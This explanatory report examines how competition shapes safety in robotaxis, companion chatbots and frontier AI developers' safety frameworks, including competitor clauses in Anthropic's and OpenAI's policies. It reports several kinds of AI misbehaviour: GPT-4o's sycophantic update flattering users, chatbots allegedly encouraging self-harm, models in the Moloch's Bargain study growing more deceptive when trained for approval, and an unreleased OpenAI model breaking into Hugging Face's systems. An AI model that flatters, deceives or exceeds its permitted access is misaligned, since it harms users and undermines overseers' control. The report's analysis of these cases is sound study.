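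Tesla is harder to reconcile with the idea that competition rewards safety. It has tested the limits of the rules and is expanding while Waymo, with far more published evidence of safety, faces new restrictions. Tesla has kept its driverless service off highways, where failures would be more dangerous, so its robotaxis have not yet faced the conditions that led to Waymo's ban.

### Does one company's accident hurt the others?

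State regulators have usually punished only the company responsible. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but not its competitors'. California suspended Cruise, and five months after the crash it allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, despite objections from local officials. In November 2026 California restricted only Waymo, and Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Dallas soon afterwards.

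This makes sense when companies use different sensors and software, so their risks are less closely related than those of the firms in Choi and colleagues' model. But some weaknesses are common across the industry. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Members of Congress then introduced a bill that would set rules for how all operators work with emergency services. Some companies have also responded voluntarily to a competitor's crash, as Toyota did when it paused its road tests after Uber's.

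An air crash hurts the whole aviation industry, but a robotaxi company may gain customers when a competitor loses its permit. That gives each company a reason to prevent its own accidents but little reason to share what it learns with competitors.

The companies have cooperated to limit what they disclose. In proceedings that ended in December 2026, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all opposed a new California requirement to publish where and when their cars can operate, arguing that the DMV already handled the matter. The Public Utilities Commission still extended public disclosure to more of its permit programmes, but asked for only a few general details.

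## Consumer chatbots: competition for attention

A company can launch a consumer chatbot without the kind of permit a robotaxi needs, and rivals can offer something similar within months. Being first therefore matters less than keeping people's attention, which companies compete for through how their chatbots behave. A warm, agreeable chatbot may bring people back more often than one that tells them they are wrong.

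In the two-developer example, cutting safety meant skipping tests before release. A chatbot company can instead adjust its product every few weeks and keep the changes that users like. Users can tell immediately whether a chatbot is pleasant, but may take months to notice that it is feeding a delusion or replacing their friends. Lenient vehicle emissions inspectors similarly attracted customers, but the exhaust harmed strangers, while a chatbot mostly harms its own users. Those users could leave, but the ones most at risk may also be the most attached.

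The total harm grows with the number of users. Suppose that making a chatbot more agreeable earns an extra 10 cents a year per user and seriously harms one user in 100,000. With 12 million users, the company gains $1.2 million and harms 120 people. With 500 million, it gains $50 million and harms 5,000. At either size, the change is profitable unless the company expects to lose more than $10,000 for each person harmed. If only one victim in 100 wins compensation, the average award has to exceed $1 million to deter the company.

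### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021. Its users create characters based on fictional or real people and talk with them. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In 2024 both founders and dozens of employees returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

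Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after developing a close relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. Other families then brought similar suits. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public, and the settlements did not establish whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

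In October 2025, under pressure from lawmakers and the lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25 and would limit their time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The company was giving up a substantial group of customers. Of its more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million belonged to people who had declared an age under 18, not counting children who lied about their age, according to court documents described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

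Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company had put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. A fuller version of the complaint, released in October, described chatbots encouraging users in 2025 to starve or cut themselves. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"* notes that it is unclear how those conversations came about. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour after the company added safety measures, but one adult's short test is weak evidence about what a distressed teenager would have seen during months of conversation.

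Character.AI held its users' attention but didn't earn enough from it to cover its computing costs. Its roughly 12 million monthly users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform, and every message used computing power. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Reuters figures in Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*.

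A flat-fee subscriber costs the company more the longer they chat, while advertising and in-app purchases can earn more from a longer visit. Character.AI added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays a report on the bankruptcy filings by the news site 404 Media. The company therefore gained a stronger financial reason to keep adults talking at about the time it was restricting children.

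The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Computing alone cost more than it earned, so it would have been losing money even without lawsuits. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the market or the courts drive out careless companies.

The bankruptcy shows the limits of holding a small company liable. Character.AI listed debts of between $50 million and $100 million and hoped to settle all legal claims against it through the bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It has agreed to sell the app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, in a deal worth about $32 million, and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million. Families and states with claims against the company may have to share that money with its other creditors.

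A sale also puts the restrictions on minors in doubt. Forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that these restrictions were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A draft sale contract in November omitted all nine conditions the states had requested (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The company has since said that it will not transfer minors' accounts or data and that the buyer is committed to its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

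### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI had far more users and money than Character.AI. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when the company updated its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025. The new version praised almost any idea and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

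OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. After a model's initial training, OpenAI trains it further to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

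OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, after three days of complaints and ridicule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's published specification for its models, which had a section against sycophancy. The company did not test whether new versions complied with that section. It has since said it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when a model's metrics are good.

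OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, not to pressure from rivals. A company without competitors could make the same mistake, since any company likes satisfied users. But competition makes disappointing them riskier, because they can switch to a rival. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and it quickly restored the old model for paying customers. The New York Times later reported that in October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

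The flattery was so obvious that users complained, and OpenAI reversed course within days. A milder version might have attracted more users and fewer complaints. The market corrected the excess, but it would not prevent harm if the most profitable level of flattery still harms some people.

### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch symbolizes competition that leaves everyone worse off.

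El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a sales market, the models wrote pitches for real electronics listed on Amazon. In an election market, they wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and in a social media market, they wrote posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each chose their favorite. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of them chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

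They compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per market and used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for deception and other problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. A score of 50% in the second column would mean training made no difference to the audience.

| Market and model | Contests won against the original | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
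|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

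The models became more persuasive in every market, and in five of the six cases they also became more deceptive, although El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric, such as accusing opponents of attacking the Constitution, rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Both models also encouraged unsafe behaviour on social media slightly more often.

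The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%. These percentages are also relative to very low starting rates. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Three separate checks of the original model's pitches differed by more than that, flagging between 18 and 26. The strongest result is Qwen's on social media, where posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

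The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the simulated people's biographies with demographic details such as age and income, the models gained at least as much in most cases. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested whether the gains would carry over to people by showing participants pairs of product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. This supports the claim that the training makes sales pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people were responding to the false claims, since most of the trained pitches contained none. El and Zou did not run the same test for elections or social media.

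Each simulated customer also made a single choice and never received the product. A real buyer could return a case that wasn't silicone, or write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Buyers can check a watch case's material more easily than users can tell whether a chatbot's sympathy is good for them, so the ability to penalise fabrications may protect users of companion chatbots less than it protects shoppers.

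The experiment measures the effects of training a model for approval, but not the effects of several companies doing so in response to one another. The GPT-4o update suggests that training for approval can have such effects outside a simulation. El and Zou also found that OpenAI's service blocked them from training a model on election content but had no comparable block on sales or social media posts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces no such restriction for any of these uses.

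### Lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, as the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google's competing Gemini model. If that is true, OpenAI was competing to launch first as well as for users' attention. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

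That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT each week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, this came to over a million people who could be affected by a small change in ChatGPT's responses. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many suicidal people would turn to any available listener.

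Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Those eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and misled the public about its safety. No court has yet established these claims.

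The states are relying on consumer protection law, which generally lets them act against misleading claims without proving that a product caused a particular death. They are also asking for the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. In the two-developer example, damages raise the cost of an accident, while taking away profits reduces what a company gains by cutting safety.

OpenAI responded that it already had parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for young users, and would work with states on policies for the wider industry, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that also apply to its competitors, but the case for them has some merit, because if a court orders only ChatGPT to become less engaging, some of its users may move to a chatbot not covered by the order.

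### California's law and the federal inquiry

California passed one of the first laws on companion chatbots in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes customer-service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

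From an earlier draft, legislators removed a provision that would have restricted the unpredictable rewards some apps use to keep people coming back. The final law addresses some of the worst outcomes but leaves companies free to compete by making chatbots more agreeable. Because its rules for minors depend on what the operator knows, companies have some reason not to check ages carefully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, arguing that it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

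In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders carry no penalty for an unsafe design, but they can give the agency evidence that users and rival companies cannot see.

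Meta changed its chatbot rules after press attention. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages, which it called mistaken. It then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or romance with teenagers, and in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

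### What changed, and for whom

Outside pressure changed how all three companies treat minors, but it is harder to say which pressure worked. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued. Meta acted within weeks of the Reuters report. Character.AI announced its ban about two weeks after California's governor signed the new law, but it was also facing lawsuits and an FTC inquiry. Most of these changes came before the law took effect, and some went beyond what it required.

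All three companies tightened their rules despite competition, which is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. However, they faced scrutiny at the same time, so each could restrict teenagers' access while its best-known rivals were doing something similar. Smaller companion apps attracted less scrutiny and may have gained the teenagers whom Character.AI turned away.

The changes for adults are less consistent. *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots* describes companies making conversations tamer for younger users while allowing erotic ones for adults. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has represented families suing chatbot companies, said that Character.AI's ban did not change the incentives behind the design, because adults were susceptible to the same manipulation. An age limit removes the users whose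 injuries lead to the most lawsuits, but the company still competes for adults' time.

The remaining legal pressure affects companies differently depending on their size. OpenAI and Meta can afford age checks and crisis procedures, and are rich enough to be worth suing. Start-ups find these measures expensive and have less to lose in court. They can also enter the market more cheaply than Character.AI did, because they can adapt open-weight models instead of developing their own. Character.AI later switched to this approach to reduce costs.

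Unlike Utah's acne pilot, California's companion chatbot law does not require companies to carry insurance or set money aside for injured users. A new company can therefore offer one of these chatbots to lonely teenagers without showing that it could pay for any harm it causes.

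## Safety policies that depend on competitors

Outsiders usually have to infer how competition affected a company's safety work. Uber, for example, never told investigators that its rivals had influenced its staffing, and the claim that OpenAI rushed its safety tests to beat Google comes from a lawsuit. The effect is easier to trace at frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, because several of them have put in writing that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do.

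Some frontier AI developers' safety frameworks include clauses that depend on what competitors do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build those safeguards in time, it would have to pause.

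Anthropic hoped that the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. Anthropic (2026) reports that both happened to some extent. Its engineers built more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and the company introduced its third safety level in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is some of the best evidence of a race to the top among frontier developers.

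The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception to let itself lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

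This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research organisation, fault the company for not correcting this reading.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, released on February 24, 2026. Its main reason was a collective action problem, in which each participant does what makes sense for itself and the group ends up worse off. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, so a pause by one may not make the world safer. If careful companies stopped and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened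 yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. And the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

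Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

A company with no rivals would still face ambiguous tests and state hackers, but it could wait until it had better tests and security. Competition therefore made these problems much harder to solve, though it did not cause them.

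The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The policy moves security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

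Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed the old rule, none would have a reason to lower its safeguards, whereas under the new rule they could all wait for each other indefinitely.

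Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation included both approaches, with some players starting with Safe and others with Unsafe before copying their rival. Comparing Anthropic to the players who started with Unsafe is harsh, because Anthropic starts with substantial protections. But a developer that wants its competitors to move first needs at least one of them to follow a different rule.

### What Anthropic commits to in each situation

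An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If developers normally achieved a ninefold improvement each year, doubling the pace would give them two years' progress in one, a roughly 81-fold improvement.

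The table summarises the version that took effect on July 8, 2026. The last row is not in Anthropic's appendix and shows what the other three rows leave out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
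| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | None | Only if it chooses to |

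The commitment to delay when ahead fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions the larger its lead. But the commitment ends when the developer loses its lead. In the model, danger is greatest when competitors are close together, and in that situation the appendix commits the developer to delay only if every relevant competitor is careful.

That condition is hard to meet because it covers every competitor, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Suppose each competitor has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards and being able to prove it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them qualify is 64% with two competitors, 41% with four, and 11% with ten.

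Anthropic might keep its safeguards even where it has not committed to doing so. It clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), and in its current policy it states that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. If it goes ahead largely because its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. These rules make it harder for the company to use its rivals as an excuse, but the decision stays with people inside or close to the company.

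The July version also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect when AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate. That aim is reasonable, but the change means the two commitments to delay could begin later.

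### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and added a competitor clause in the second version, in April 2025. That version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

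Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It has to meet four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
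- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". AI safety experts disagreed about the changes.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own. If a rival's safeguards score 2 out of 10, a company scoring 8 could drop to 3 and still be more protective. Anthropic's 2024 exception did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than the other developer.

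Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to this assessment, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because dangerous models were already available, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

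It is not yet clear whether the clause will last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new practices as a work in progress.

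OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause remains its written policy. However, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it was pausing training and holding back models when it needed more time, and that its new requirements were slowing releases. It has also proposed common standards so that careful developers do not lose out to others, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the race model, because OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage that its policy offered a way to avoid. But it was responding to a serious incident of its own, not to a careless rival, so it has not shown how it would behave in the situation the clause describes.

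### How the idea spread

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also published its first safety framework without a competitor clause, in May 2024. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept wording that describes some safeguards as much less valuable if only one company uses them. It may also relax security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

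*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their frameworks to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models.

Companies' safety policies differ in how they account for competitors' models. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the abilities people already have from existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon uses a similar test, which might include other companies' models. Neither company says it would reduce its safeguards because a rival had weak ones. Meta's test is unusual because a model reaches its critical threshold only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If two companies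 release equally dangerous models, either one is enough to enable the catastrophe, so neither is unique. Meta had not explained how it would apply the test in such a case.

Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April 2025. The companies read each other's policies, and OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that some of its new reporting requirements paralleled Anthropic's. The timing is consistent with competitor clauses spreading by imitation, as the frameworks themselves did, but doesn't prove it, because all three companies faced the same rivals at the same time.

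### Three judgements a company must get right

Williams and colleagues focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. They consider the idea sensible, since a model that tells people only what they could find with a search engine adds little danger. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Regulators in European transport, for instance, require new systems to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, and an aircraft maker would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival's aircraft had killed more passengers.

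A company that wants to lower its safeguards in this way has to judge how dangerous the competitor's model is. This is difficult even for a company's own models. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on announcements and published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. If it overestimates the danger, it may weaken its own safeguards unnecessarily.

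The company also has to judge how well the competitor has protected its model. This is difficult because developers keep some safeguards secret, others can't be seen by using the model, and different methods can achieve the same protection. A company that underestimates its rival's safeguards could therefore reduce its own by mistake. The rival might then see the reduction and reduce its safeguards too, starting a race between two companies that had both been careful.

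Finally, the company has to judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Suppose a terrorist could already use one unprotected model to make a biological weapon. A second unprotected model adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that people always know which model is most dangerous, and they think two models probably complement each other in some cases.

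For accidents, the argument is weaker still, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. If a careless chatbot company has 10 million users and a company with 200 million adopts the same standard, the number of people at risk rises from 10 million to 210 million. The risk of losing control over AI systems can add up similarly. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and escaped models might also help each other.

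Companies can each judge their own changes accurately and still produce a bad result together. Suppose six companies in turn each make a change that increases the total risk by 5%, and each decides that 5% is too little to matter. After all six have acted, the risk is 34% higher. Each company also compares itself with a baseline that the previous one has already raised. Medical devices have a similar problem, since regulators can clear a device because it resembles an earlier one that nobody tested on patients.

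A competitor clause may not protect a company in court. A company that installs a safeguard and later removes it because of a rival has shown that it knew about the danger. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable. Williams and colleagues did not do a full legal analysis for AI.

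### The companies' answer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on one model do little to reduce the total risk if a dangerous and badly protected model is already available. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small, and OpenAI that the other developer's release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Neither company cited the cost of safeguards, although Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters.

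Anthropic's later argument goes further, because it defends continuing to develop more powerful models, not just relaxing safeguards on existing ones. The argument depends on what competitors would do if Anthropic paused. If they would carry on regardless, Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing and would reduce the danger only by its own share of it. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed leads its rivals to slow down too. On that view, Anthropic gave up a way to slow its rivals when it dropped its promise.

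How much Anthropic gave up depends on whether anyone believed its promise to pause. Williams and Freund already thought it was unlikely to pause, and the exception allowed it not to. In their view, the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or admit that it would not pause alone. The second option would have encouraged it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to prefer the third option because it was more honest and because the risk reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

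Williams and Freund still have concerns. A report admitting unacceptable risk will not alarm governments as much as a pause by a leading developer would have. Other companies may cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. Anthropic also largely reviews its own work. It must seek outside review only when a highly capable model is involved and it has removed important information from the public report, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. If competition is the reason Anthropic can't act alone, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation.

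### What the law now requires

Governments have started to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 was the first American state law to do so. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
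| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", whatever their revenue | Assess and reduce severe risks; publish a summary of their framework | Published July 2025 |

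The details of the New York and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The state laws mostly require disclosure, and they leave room for competitor clauses. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer decides how strict that framework is. If the framework contains a competitor clause, the company can use it without breaking the law. If it doesn't, the company has to publish a revised framework and explain the change within 30 days. A company can therefore still match a careless rival, but it now has to do so openly. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold.

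The EU code may be stricter. According to Williams and colleagues, it seems to let companies compare a model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It is unclear whether companies can do the same when choosing safeguards against misuse or accidents.

OpenAI's response to SB 53 and the EU code suggests how a legal minimum might work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both, has rules for accepting risk that make no exception for what competitors do. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. The document also covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

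If OpenAI reduced its safeguards under the competitor clause, it would still have to pass this second test, but OpenAI also judges what counts as acceptable. Anthropic likewise deals with legal requirements in a separate document, so both companies keep their competitor provisions outside the frameworks they are legally required to follow.

Independent audits could make a larger difference. Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence of them, and it admits that it will often lack this information. If auditors checked every large developer and published enough of their findings, each company would have better grounds for trusting the others. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and then only for large developers.

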